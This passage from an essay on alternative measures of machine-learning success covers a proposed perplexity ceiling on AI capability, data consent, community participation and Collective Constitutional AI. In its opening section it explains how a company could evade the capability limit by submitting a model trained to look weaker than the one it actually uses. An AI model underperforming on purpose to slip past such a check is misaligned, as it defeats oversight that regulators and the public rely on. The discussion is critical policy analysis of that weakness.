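Researchers usually treat a higher performance score as good news. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed using one as a safety limit. On 30 November its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on how far their models may exceed human ability, and go past each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), the suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, a long-standing measure of how well a model predicts text:

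$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

*N* is the number of words in a text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th word, given the words before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, so an upper limit on ability would be expressed as a minimum perplexity.

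Perplexity suits this purpose partly because a computer can calculate it without a human or machine judge, and it doesn't depend on which exam questions someone chose. Models that predict text better have also tended to be better at most other things, which is the same pattern that let Ren and colleagues summarize ability in a single score. The limit would work because of this pattern, even though it made safety hard to tell from ability in their case.

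Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

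The limit faces two strong objections. First, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep adding ability this way. Second, the limit would give companies a reason to make their models look worse than they are, the opposite of the incentive on a leaderboard. Making a model look better takes at least some skill or luck, but a company could make it look worse by training the version it submits to predict badly. A published perplexity would therefore prove little unless outside inspectors could examine the model the company actually uses and how it was trained.

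## Consent as a measure of success

Researchers can assess a robot's safety by watching it work, but to find out whether the people in its training photographs agreed to be included, they need to know how the data was collected. None of the hundred influential papers that Birhane and colleagues annotated considered the consent, welfare or even awareness of the people whose pictures end up in large image datasets. To use consent as a measure of success, researchers would have to record whether people agreed and publish that alongside the model's accuracy.

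### Whose consent, and what kind

Consent could cover several groups. Some people appear in the data, in photographs, recordings or medical files. Others wrote the text or took the pictures, and paid annotators label the examples. The last group is the people the finished system is used on, such as a patient whose scan it analyses or a passer-by whose face a police camera checks against a list. A single photograph can involve a photographer, a subject and an annotator, and none of them can consent for the others.

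People can also consent in different ways. Under an opt-in rule, a developer uses material only if the person has said yes, while an opt-out rule lets the developer use it unless the person has said no. A licence is permission that an owner publishes in advance for anyone who follows its conditions. With collective consent, a community decides through its own institutions about something its members share, such as a language.

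A consent rate can depend more on how silence is counted than on what people want. Suppose that, of 100 website owners, 2 have agreed to AI training, 8 have refused and 90 have said nothing. The consent rate is 2% under an opt-in rule, which counts only those who agreed, and 92% under an opt-out rule, which counts everyone who hasn't refused.

### Photographs of people

In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) listed six well-known image collections, the largest with more than 300 million pictures. They gave the number of images obtained with consent as zero for all six.

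Those zeros reflect the fact that people built the collections by gathering pictures from the web without asking anyone. They are a crude measure, because many of the pictures have nobody in them. About 23% of the 79 million pictures in Tiny Images show people. Prabhu and Birhane ran face-detection software on the main version of ImageNet and found 101,070 people in 83,436 images. A better measure would be the share of identifiable people who agreed. For ImageNet that would still be zero, but out of roughly 100,000 people instead of more than a million pictures.

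The lack of consent put people at risk. Some of the ImageNet pictures showed women who had been photographed on a beach or up a skirt without their knowledge. With a commercial face-search service, Prabhu and Birhane could easily identify people in such pictures, including teachers and professors, and a blackmailer could do the same.

Some dataset makers had relied on Creative Commons licences, which let strangers reuse a work. Prabhu and Birhane call this a fallacy, because such a licence covers only copyright, which normally belongs to the photographer, and the person in the picture may know nothing about the licence. They cite a 2007 dispute over a billboard on which the phone company Virgin Mobile used a schoolgirl's photograph.

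Around this time, the makers of Tiny Images withdrew the dataset after Prabhu and Birhane reported racist and misogynistic labels in it. According to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), they said there were too many pictures to check by eye, and that at 32 by 32 pixels the pictures were too small. The owners of two face datasets, MegaFace and IBM's Diversity in Faces, deleted them after other investigations. ImageNet's team had already judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive and planned to remove them. Removing insulting labels is worthwhile, but it doesn't obtain consent from the people in the remaining pictures.

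Prabhu and Birhane suggest replacing some pictures with new ones of people who consent and receive fair pay. They also ask whether only rich institutions could then afford a dataset, and whether most of the volunteers would be people who need the money.

### What website owners allow

For text, the usual evidence of consent is a file called robots.txt. Website owners use it to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which parts of a site to avoid. It isn't legally enforceable, but the major search engines follow it.

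Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, audited these files for three collections of web text that developers use to train language models: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to each collection, about 3,950 sites in all, and a random 10,000 of the roughly 10 million sites that all three share. Then they retrieved old copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service, month by month, from January 2016 to April 2024. Their main measure was

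$$\text{restricted share} = \frac{\text{tokens from sites that fully block at least one AI crawler}}{\text{all tokens}}$$

where tokens are words or pieces of words, and the AI crawlers include those of two non-profit web archives whose data developers use. In mid-2023 the share was about 1%. By April 2024 it was between 5% and 7%, and among the largest sites it had risen from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. News sites accounted for much of the change.

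The rise began just after OpenAI and Google introduced separate names for their AI crawlers. Before that, website owners had no simple way to refuse AI training while staying in search results, so some may have objected all along.

The measure also counts a site as restricted if its owner blocks only one company. Among the largest sites in C4, owners blocked OpenAI's crawler for 25.9% of the tokens, Anthropic's for 13.3% and Meta's for 4.1%. Most owners who blocked OpenAI's crawler but not Meta's probably hadn't heard of Meta's or hadn't updated the file, rather than choosing to let Meta in. About 4.5% of sites blocked crawler names that Anthropic doesn't recognise but didn't block its real crawler.

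Refusal was rare in robots.txt, but restrictions were common in the terms of service. Between 45% and 55% of the tokens came from sites whose terms restricted the use of their data in some way, though the margins of error are wide. Lawyers can write detailed conditions in the terms, such as allowing research but not commercial use, but most crawlers ignore them.

Longpre and colleagues forecast that the restricted share would rise by another 2 to 4 percentage points by April 2025. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) report a result that roughly fits this forecast. They applied the robots.txt files of January 2025 to another collection, FineWeb-Edu, and had to remove 8% of its tokens.

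### What obeying opt-outs costs

Fan and colleagues wanted to know how much worse a model becomes if its developers respect these refusals. They call the difference the data compliance gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{score with all the data} - \text{score with opted-out sites removed}$$

To measure the gap, the researchers trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. The models differed only in whether their training text included sites whose owners had since opted out. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained with those sites averaged 42.5% and the model trained without them averaged 42.8%, a gap of −0.3 points.

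The compliant model's lead comes from one test. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, it scored 57.5% and the other model 52.2%, where guessing would give 50%. On the other nine tests, it averaged 41.1% and the other model 41.4%. The gap is tiny with or without WinoGrande, but models this small may be too weak to show a larger one. On a five-option test of common sense, both scored between 20% and 21%, where guessing would give 20%. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for larger models.

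In medicine, however, respecting opt-outs appeared to lower performance. Researchers took a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, none from sites that had opted out, and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without medical pages from opted-out sites. The medical pages raised its score from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about biomedical research, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a test of health and science facts. Some of the second gain may be noise, since adding mathematics and science pages instead of medical ones raised the same score by 1.1 points. A gap of about two points would still matter to a hospital, and it makes sense in medicine because a few large publishers hold much of the best material.

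Removing news publishers had little effect on performance. When Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news sites, the general average was 42.6%. They attribute the small effect partly to other sites copying articles or reporting the same facts. Even after they removed the sites that had opted out, 0.267% of the remaining documents shared a 50-word run with a New York Times page, compared with 0.354% before. Obeying the opt-outs reduced performance only slightly, partly because some of the newspaper's text stayed in the data. A rule that also removed the copies would respect the publisher's wishes better, but might reduce performance more.

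### Training only on licensed text

A stricter approach is to use only text that comes with permission. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, gathered eight terabytes of text from 30 sources. All of it was either in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They trained Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens from this collection. The table compares Comma with the first version of Meta's Llama, which is the same size and was trained on as many tokens, but of unlicensed text.

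| Test | What it covers | Comma (%) | Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general knowledge | **42.4** | 34.8 |
| HumanEval | writing short programs | **36.5** | 19.9 |
| HellaSwag | how everyday situations continue | 62.6 | **76.2** |
| PIQA | practical know-how | 70.8 | **77.2** |
| All 11 tests | average | **54.7** | 53.4 |
| The 9 tests without coding | average | 58.9 | **59.9** |

Programmers and scientists often publish their code and papers under open licences, but people who write about their hobbies seldom do, and the HellaSwag benchmark depends heavily on such writing. Requiring a licence therefore changed the mix of knowledge in the model more than the amount. Which model leads depends on whether the average includes the two coding tests.

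Llama was also two years older, and developers had learned a lot about preparing data in the meantime. In a fairer comparison, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on different datasets. The model trained on the openly licensed text averaged 40.8% on seven tests, while the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, averaged 43.7%. That difference of about three points is the best available estimate of how much the licence requirement lowers scores at that scale.

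The bigger drawback is probably the limited quantity of data. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size that trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3% on the 11 tests. The openly licensed dataset has roughly 460 billion tokens after filtering, so a developer would have to repeat it nearly 80 times to train on as many. Kandpal and colleagues had already repeated some sources up to 16 times for a two-trillion-token version of Comma, and they warn that repeating sources that often may bring diminishing returns. The supply of openly licensed text is growing, though, and about half of the dataset's text dates from 2020 or later.

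### Apertus

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied the opt-out rule at a much larger scale when they trained the Swiss model Apertus. In *Apertus*, they describe checking the robots.txt files of the largest websites, up to a million in English and a million in other languages. If an owner was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, the team deleted everything from that site, including pages collected years earlier when the owner allowed it. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. They also used a training method that makes a model much less likely to repeat passages word for word.

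They released two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Here they are beside Meta's models of the same sizes, before any training as chatbots:

| Model | Language understanding, average (%) | Factual knowledge, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | **65.8** | **56.9** |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 |
| Apertus 70B | **67.5** | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | **66.7** |

The larger Apertus is well behind on factual knowledge, but the opt-outs are unlikely to be the main reason. The team filtered the smaller model's training text in the same way, and that model beat its rival on the factual average. This average favours Apertus somewhat, because it includes several tests of regional knowledge and about 40% of the model's training text was in languages other than English. On MMLU alone, the smaller Apertus was 1.8 points behind and the larger one 10.7. Hernández-Cano and colleagues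 note that the difference between their own two models is unusually small, which suggests that something about how they trained the larger one limited its performance.

The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre where they trained it. The new version can also handle images and audio. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), one of the project's leaders says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had more than four million downloads in its first year but still has weaknesses on key tasks.

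### Consent by a community

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software that could transcribe the Māori language. In 2018 it asked speakers to record themselves reading sentences aloud. About 2,500 people opted in, knowing what the recordings were for, and contributed more than 300 hours of speech in ten days.

Te Hiku also set a second consent requirement, for using the recordings. It regards itself as their guardian, not their owner, and it wrote a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Anyone who wants to use the data has to ask Te Hiku, which considers whether the use respects Māori customs and benefits Māori people. Te Hiku wants to stop outside companies from taking the recordings and selling the language back to its speakers.

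This protects people against uses that no volunteer could have foreseen. It also raises the question of who may speak for a community, since some speakers might prefer to let everyone use their recordings. And it conflicts with the Common Pile's idea of consent. Kandpal and colleagues accept only licences that allow any purpose, so they would have to exclude Te Hiku's recordings. Te Hiku's dataset is one of the most carefully consensual in the field, but it would score zero on a measure that counted open licences.

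### Objections to the measure

A robots.txt file is weak evidence of what people want, because the site's owner writes it, and the people who wrote the posts or appear in the photographs may disagree with it or never have heard of it. Longpre and colleagues do not treat the absence of a restriction as consent. Licences are better evidence, but Kandpal and colleagues admit that an author who chose an open licence may not have had AI training in mind. People also sometimes republish others' work under licences they had no right to grant.

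Opting out also puts the work on the person who objects. A website owner has to list every crawler by name and update the list as new companies appear. The Apertus team treated a missing robots.txt file as permission, so it counted owners who had never heard of the file as consenting. Many owners now block all crawlers to be safe, which also shuts out web archives and academic researchers.

Asking everyone first would be fairer but may not be feasible. At five minutes each, contacting the owners of the 10 million sites that Longpre and colleagues sampled from would take more than 400 working years. A company that spends $100 million on one model could pay for that, but a university could not. The larger problem, which money wouldn't solve, is that most owners would probably never answer, and many didn't write what is on their sites. Paying the people who did would cost far more. Kandpal and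 colleagues cite an estimate of billions of dollars, even at low wages.

Requiring consent can also leave some groups underrepresented in the data. Suppose a clinic has scans from 900 patients in one group and 100 in another, and 80% of the first group agree to let it use their scans but only 40% of the second do, perhaps because doctors have treated them badly. The smaller group's share of the data falls from 10% to about 5%, and a model trained on it will probably work less well for that group. Using the scans without consent would give those patients another reason for distrust. The clinic could instead find out why they refuse, and report the model's accuracy for each group alongside the consent rate.

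### Does public text need consent at all?

Many people think training a model on public web pages doesn't require consent. Anyone may read a public page and learn from it without asking the author. Copyright protects an author's expression, not facts or ideas, and a model that has learned grammar and history from a million pages has taken little from any one of them. Fan and colleagues cite a 2023 statement by the Library Copyright Alliance that training is generally fair use, the American exception that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. On this view, only output that is too similar to a protected work infringes copyright.

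The argument is strong for facts and weaker when a model competes with the people it learned from. Longpre and colleagues found that news made up nearly 40% of the text from the largest sites in C4, yet fewer than 1% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations were about news. More than 30% were requests for creative writing, so novelists may have more reason than reporters to worry about competition. The sample came from a website for technical users, so its percentages are rough. The argument also doesn't justify using photographs of people on a beach, whose objection is about privacy, not copyright.

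The European Union lets companies copy works for data analysis unless the owner has opted out, and since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting those refusals. In the United States, two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, in cases against Anthropic and Meta. The judge in the Anthropic case did not extend this to pirated copies that the company had kept, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The judge in the Meta case stressed that the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. These trial court rulings do not bind other courts.

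Researchers can report consent without waiting for the courts. They can state how much electricity a model used without claiming that using electricity is wrong, and they could likewise state how much of the data came with permission.

### A results table with consent in it

The following table gives an example using two invented models. The middle five rows divide up all the training data, so they add up to 100%.

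| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **84.0%** | 81.5% |
| Data whose authors agreed to AI training | 1% | 12% |
| Data under an open licence or out of copyright | 9% | 58% |
| Data with no objection found | 62% | 30% |
| Data used despite an objection | 8% | 0% |
| Data nobody checked | 20% | 0% |
| Identifiable people in images who agreed | 0 of 100,000 | 4,100 of 5,000 |
| Annotators who knew the purpose and could decline tasks | not recorded | 240 of 240 |
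| People in the trial who agreed to the system's use | not recorded | 188 of 200 |

If only express agreement counted as consent, P would have a consent rate of 1% and Q 12%. Counting open licences as well would raise the rates to 10% and 70%, and counting silence too would raise them to 72% and 100%. Q has the higher rate under all three definitions, but its accuracy is 2.5 points lower than P's, and its consent rate exceeds 70% only if silence counts. Collective consent can't be expressed as a percentage, so a dataset like Te Hiku's would need a note on who decided and on what conditions.

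If researchers competed on measures of consent, Goodhart's law would apply to those measures. A social network could add a sentence about AI training to its terms of service, wait for its users to click "accept", and report that 100% of them had agreed. Reviewers would need to see the wording of the request and know whether people could refuse and still use the service, and how many refused.

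## Participation as a measure of success

Participation, the third alternative that Birhane's team named, concerns whether people have a say in what the finished system will do. A woman who agrees to the use of her photograph doesn't get that say. Researchers use "participation" for anything from a two-hour workshop to a community running its own project, so anyone measuring it has to distinguish between these.

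### Arnstein's ladder

The usual tool for measuring participation comes from city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, sorted the ways American officials involved poor residents in public programmes into eight rungs, by how much power the residents got. The table applies her rungs to an invented case, a city that wants software to rank applicants for public housing.

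| Rung | What happens | What tenants can change | Can they stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | tenants sit on a committee that exists to endorse the plan | nothing | no |
| 2. Therapy | staff hold sessions to cure tenants of their distrust | nothing | no |
| 3. Informing | the city posts out a leaflet about the ranking | nothing | no |
| 4. Consultation | the city surveys tenants | whatever the city accepts | no |
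| 5. Placation | a few tenants join an advisory board | whatever the city accepts | no |
| 6. Partnership | tenants and the city negotiate the rules | the rules, jointly | by refusing to agree |
| 7. Delegated power | tenants hold most seats on the board that sets the rules | the rules | yes |
| 8. Citizen control | a tenants' organisation runs the system | everything | yes |

Arnstein called the first two rungs of her ladder non-participation and the next three tokenism. Even on the fifth rung, residents may advise but officials keep the right to decide. She admitted that the ladder is a simplification.

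Researchers applying the ladder to an AI project could record who took part, at what stage, what they could change, whether they could stop the project, and what they earned. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a similar minimum for an online atlas of participatory projects: the stage, the groups involved, the decisions they influenced, and how their input reached those decisions. Pay reveals little about power, so it needs its own entry. A company can ignore a focus group it pays well, and volunteers can run a whole project unpaid.

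Counting participants would be easier, but it would give absurd results. ImageNet would count as one of the most participatory datasets ever built because it had thousands of paid labellers, even though they only judged the pictures they were shown.

### Masakhane

In 2018, only 5 of the 2,695 author affiliations at the five main conferences on language processing were African. Masakhane, an online research community founded the following year, set out to change this. According to *Masakhane* (2020), its aims included building a community of African researchers and producing data and tools for African languages.

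*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) describes a research community that anyone could join, without qualifications or a fixed role. Someone who joined to translate school materials might end up building the software. Members voted on the agendas of weekly meetings, and tutorials showed newcomers how to train a translation system on computers they could use for free. Within a year the community had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries.

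The participants also decided what to measure. Thirty-three of them chose the language pairs they valued most and built 46 benchmarks, mostly for translating from English into 39 African languages. They had less choice over the text, because for many of these languages little existed beyond a collection that missionaries had translated. Most of the training and test sentences came from that collection.

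Eleven participants then checked translations in their own languages, often with help from family or friends. They corrected the systems' output, and the researchers counted the corrections:

$$\text{edit rate} = \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{number of words in the corrected translation}}$$

They compared this with BLEU, the usual automatic score, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. The last two columns are for a COVID-19 survey, using the volunteers' corrected versions as the reference.

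| Language | BLEU on religious text | BLEU on the survey | Edit rate on the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 22.3 | 0.3 | 1.11 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 23.3 | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| Fon | 31.1 | 15.4 | 0.92 |
| Igbo | 34.9 | 11.9 | 0.85 |
| Hausa (first of two checkers) | 41.1 | 27.0 | 0.71 |
| Shona | 30.8 | 31.3 | 0.53 |
| Yoruba | 38.6 | 85.9 | 0.09 |

The Dendi system scored only slightly worse than the Pidgin one on the benchmark, but the volunteer who corrected it had to make more edits than there were words. Nekoto and colleagues conclude that the benchmark score overstated quality for every language except Yoruba, which is a little too strong, since Shona held steady. Part of the drop comes from the change of subject, because the survey was full of medical terms. But people who correct a machine's sentence usually stay close to its wording, which should have raised the survey scores. The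 figures for individual languages are rough because each had one or two checkers.

The Igbo result shows that speakers contributed more than labour. Igbo has many dialects and the training text mixed them, so the volunteer, an Igbo speaker, had to choose one before correcting anything. That choice in effect decided what counted as a correct translation. A team without Igbo speakers would have used the reference translations unchanged and probably never noticed there was a choice to make.

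Nekoto and colleagues judged the whole project by the number and variety of its participants, languages and publications, and by the health of the community. In a voluntary survey, 86.5% of respondents said the project had helped them find mentors or collaborators. Nekoto and colleagues did not compare it with a conventional team, so the results show that such a project can work, but not how much better it works. The project did, however, carry out the first human evaluations for several of these languages.

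### WeBuildAI

412 Food Rescue, an American non-profit, sends volunteers to collect donated food and take it to organisations that need it. Someone has to decide which organisation gets each donation. Sending food to the nearest one saves volunteers' time, but it may leave poorer or more remote places with little.

In 2019 Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI*, reported a year's work with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff, who designed a program to make these choices. Each participant built a small computer model of their own priorities. For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the program adds up the rankings with a voting rule called the Borda count:

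$$\text{points}(a) = \sum_i \big(m - r_i(a)\big)$$

*m* is the number of possible recipients and *r*ᵢ(*a*) is the rank model *i* gives recipient *a*. Suppose five models are ranking three recipients. Three models rank a food pantry first, a shelter second and a school third. The other two rank the shelter first, the school second and the pantry last. The pantry gets 6 points, the shelter 7 and the school 2. The shelter wins, even though most of the models ranked the pantry first, because no model ranked the shelter last. A simple majority vote would have sent the food to the pantry, so whoever picks the voting rule also has some power over the result, and in this case the rule was part of the researchers' framework.

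The program distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers without losing efficiency. Participants trusted it and thought it fair, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in how the non-profit's managers had been making decisions. However, the comparison used records of past donations, not live deliveries. It also did not isolate the effect of participation, since an engineer working alone might also have written a program that beat the dispatchers. *The Right to AI* (2025) calls for comparing participatory and non-participatory systems on outcomes such as fairness and community trust.

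A model of somebody's priorities also goes out of date. One researcher who had built a system for allocating resources told an interviewer that people's values shifted while they were comparing the options, so modelling those values felt like "trying to hit a moving target". Lee and colleagues found that the way people build their models may influence the beliefs they express.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

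Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles such as "Choose the response that is least negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful". Anthropic's staff wrote the standard version. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes another version, which 1,002 American adults helped to write. The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region.

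Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127, of which 275 remained once the researchers had removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that training could not satisfy, such as reporting crimes. Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement by

$$\text{consensus}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

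which multiplies the share of each group *g* that agrees with statement *s*. The cut-off was about 0.72, chosen so that the public constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The formula protects minorities more than simple majority rule would. If 95% of a group of 700 agree with a statement, but only 40% of a group of 300 do, then 78.5% of all voters are in favour, but the statement fails because its consensus score is only 0.38. However, the formula protects only the groups that the software finds. Suppose the 700 include 50 disabled people who all reject a statement that everyone else supports. The score is still 0.93, so the statement passes.

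About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people, and it described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid. Huang and colleagues trained two models that were identical apart from their constitutions. The models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model, 72.4% for the Anthropic one) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of the BBQ benchmark. Raters found no clear difference in helpfulness and a small difference in harmlessness, but the paper's text and table contradict each other on which model was more harmless.

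Later work showed that accuracy on BBQ partly reflects reasoning ability, but these two models were about equally able, so the lower bias probably does come from the constitution. The researchers judged the resulting model mostly with the same benchmarks as any other model, and did not directly measure whether it obeys the principles the public helped choose. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated the question.

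The public model's answers to opinion-poll questions resembled Americans' answers slightly less than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. This is probably because participants had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion. A model can therefore do what people asked without answering as they would. This distinction matters for survey-based benchmarks such as the one in *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), which compares a model's answers with those that people around the world gave to the World Values Survey. The benchmark can show whose values a model resembles, but the people surveyed had no say in the model or the test.

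### Where people get a say now

Mushkani's atlas is the widest view of recent practice, covering 131 projects, 96 of which began in 2021 or later. People took part in defining the problem in 85 projects, in governance in 72 and in evaluation in 57, but in training the model in only 16 and in developing it in 9. The atlas is a partial sample. Its searches were mostly in English and German, and more than half the projects are in the United States, Britain, Canada or Kenya.

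Some researchers have recently tried to involve people before there is a system to evaluate. Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026), in *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, worked with Detroit's food sovereignty movement, which wants local people to control their own food supply. In workshops, participants imagined how new technologies might affect that aim. The researchers object that marginalised communities can usually respond only after a technology has done harm.

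Examples of affected people setting a benchmark's questions or scoring are harder to find. Masakhane's benchmarks from 2020 remain the clearest. The 57 projects with participation in evaluation may include others, but participation in those projects ranges from trying out a finished product to deciding what counts as a good one.

### Work, decoration and consultation

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned against "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, by which they mean a long-term partnership with shared benefits. They argue that machine learning already involves a lot of participation as work, because people label pictures, solve CAPTCHAs and correct a system's mistakes, often unpaid and without knowing it. Sloane and colleagues want developers to ask these people for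 consent, let them opt out and offer to pay them.

Paying participants would not settle who benefits from their work. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) points out that companies can take the data Masakhane's volunteers published and build products that return nothing to them. Te Hiku's licence for its Māori recordings guards against this, but it also keeps the data out of general use. The paper also gives an older example of participation for show. In the 1920s, British colonial administrators ruled through local chiefs, which made British orders look like local decisions.

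*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) has the best figures on ordinary practice. It draws on 80 research papers whose authors reported using participatory methods, and on interviews with 12 of those authors.

| What happened | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| Participants helped to shape the system's purpose | 8 |
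| Participants had a say in the model itself | 8 |
| Community members took part from start to finish | 3 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |

All 80 projects let people comment on the user interface. In 68, researchers gathered people's preferences through methods such as surveys and interviews, and in 57 of those they did so only once. Some projects used stand-ins, such as teachers speaking for children or actors playing patients. Most of this is consultation in Arnstein's terms.

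The zero in the last row is less damning than it looks, because a project whose participants decided against AI would probably never have produced a paper about designing an AI system. Since a successful veto leaves little trace, there is reason to record whether people *could* have stopped a project. The atlas seems more encouraging, with 39 community-led projects and only 6 public consultations. The two findings can both be accurate, because Mushkani admitted only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions.

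Researchers replied in the interviews that they had little time or money and that a little participation is better than none. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," one of them said. Their defence is often fair, because two hours with the right nurse could prevent a serious mistake. Delgado and colleagues answer that token participation can be worse than nothing if it uses people's time for someone else's benefit or replaces a real say. *The Right to AI* adds that people tire of repeated consultations that change nothing.

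### Models meant for everyone

It is possible to identify the people who care about food donations in one city, but a model that writes poems, diagnoses rashes and marks homework has no such identifiable group. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that general-purpose models therefore have a "participatory ceiling". The companies that own them have little reason to share control, and the questions put to participants become too abstract for them to use what they know. A teacher can say a good deal about the risks of a particular tutoring program in her classroom, but if she is asked whether an AI should above all be respectful or convey clear intentions, she can only guess what effect her answer will have.

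They rate Collective Constitutional AI a step above consultation for its aims and choice of participants, but as consultation for what people could decide and how they took part. Participants could vote on principles, but not on whether to build the model, what else to train it on or who might use it. The rating is accurate, though a thousand people changed about half the ideas in a constitution, which is more than most consultations achieve.

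They propose moving participation closer to particular uses. Between the general model and the finished product, they would add a middle layer for a whole field, such as medicine or journalism, which non-profits, unions or local governments could own. For software that writes up doctors' appointments, patient groups could pool recordings of different accents and list the errors to test for. Each clinic could then decide whether it wanted the software at all. These cases are hypothetical, and a specialised model still has the faults of the general model it is built on. But the proposal suits benchmarks well, because patient groups don't need a company's permission to write a test and can apply it to any publicly available model.

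### When participants get it wrong

People who are given power may choose badly. The drivers in a food programme might vote for short trips even if the hungriest neighbourhood is the farthest away. If drivers outnumbered everyone else, the Borda count would not prevent their preference from winning.

The people who take part may also differ from those the system affects. *Power to the People?* notes that invitations usually miss the worst-off, who may lack the time, the literacy or the contacts. Even the balanced sample for the public constitution left out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because their answers had caused problems in a trial run. About 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT at around that time, so the screening may have excluded a large minority. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screening would not bias the result too much, which is hard to check without asking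 the people who were left out.

The process behind the public constitution mostly avoided disagreement by dropping divisive statements, and nobody gave the model a rule for conflicts between popular principles. That is tolerable for a list of general virtues, but it would not work for the loan example, where different kinds of fairness are mathematically incompatible and any choice between them disadvantages someone.

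These problems are an argument for limiting participants' power, but not a good one for leaving the decisions to engineers, who are also unrepresentative, disagree with one another and make harmful choices. *Power to the People?* argues that a company's workshop cannot replace democratic institutions, and that some decisions belong to legislatures. A housing board run by tenants would still have to obey discrimination law.

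### A result or a procedure?

Unlike higher accuracy, more participation is often not an improvement. Few people want to help govern their spam filter, and Delgado and colleagues do not treat full ownership as the right goal for every project. Ranking projects by their level of participation would push developers to hold unnecessary meetings. Some benefits of participation are also hard to count. *Power to the People?* mentions a sense of empowerment and the slow spread of knowledge, and suggests that the measures may be at fault. A system's effects on a community can be measured separately from participation, whoever designed the system.

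Participation makes more sense as a way of deciding what to score. A speaker chose which dialect counts as correct in an Igbo translation. Donors, drivers and charities decided how much extra driving a fairer distribution of donations was worth. These choices can't be based on accuracy, because people have to make them before accuracy can be measured.

Many people think that those subject to a system's decisions have a right to a say in them, whether or not their participation improves the system. By that standard, a rigged election is a failure even if the better candidate wins. Someone who holds this view should treat participation as a condition that a project meets or fails, and publish a record of who could change what in the project alongside the performance scores, without combining the two into a single score.

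It is unclear whether participation also produces better tests, but this would be fairly easy to study. Patients could write half the questions in a medical benchmark and researchers the other half, and the researchers could then rank the same models on each half. If the rankings agreed, the patients' time might be better used on something else, but if they differed, hospitals would have good reason to ask who wrote the test before trusting the score.

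## Effects on communities and the environment as measures of success

Patients can help to write a medical test, but no test can show whether a hospital's patients recover sooner after it adopts the winning model. Birhane's team wanted success to take account of the communities and the environment that machine learning affects, and most of those effects begin only when somebody uses a system. An effect is a difference between two outcomes:

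$$\text{effect} = \text{outcome with the system} - \text{outcome without it}$$

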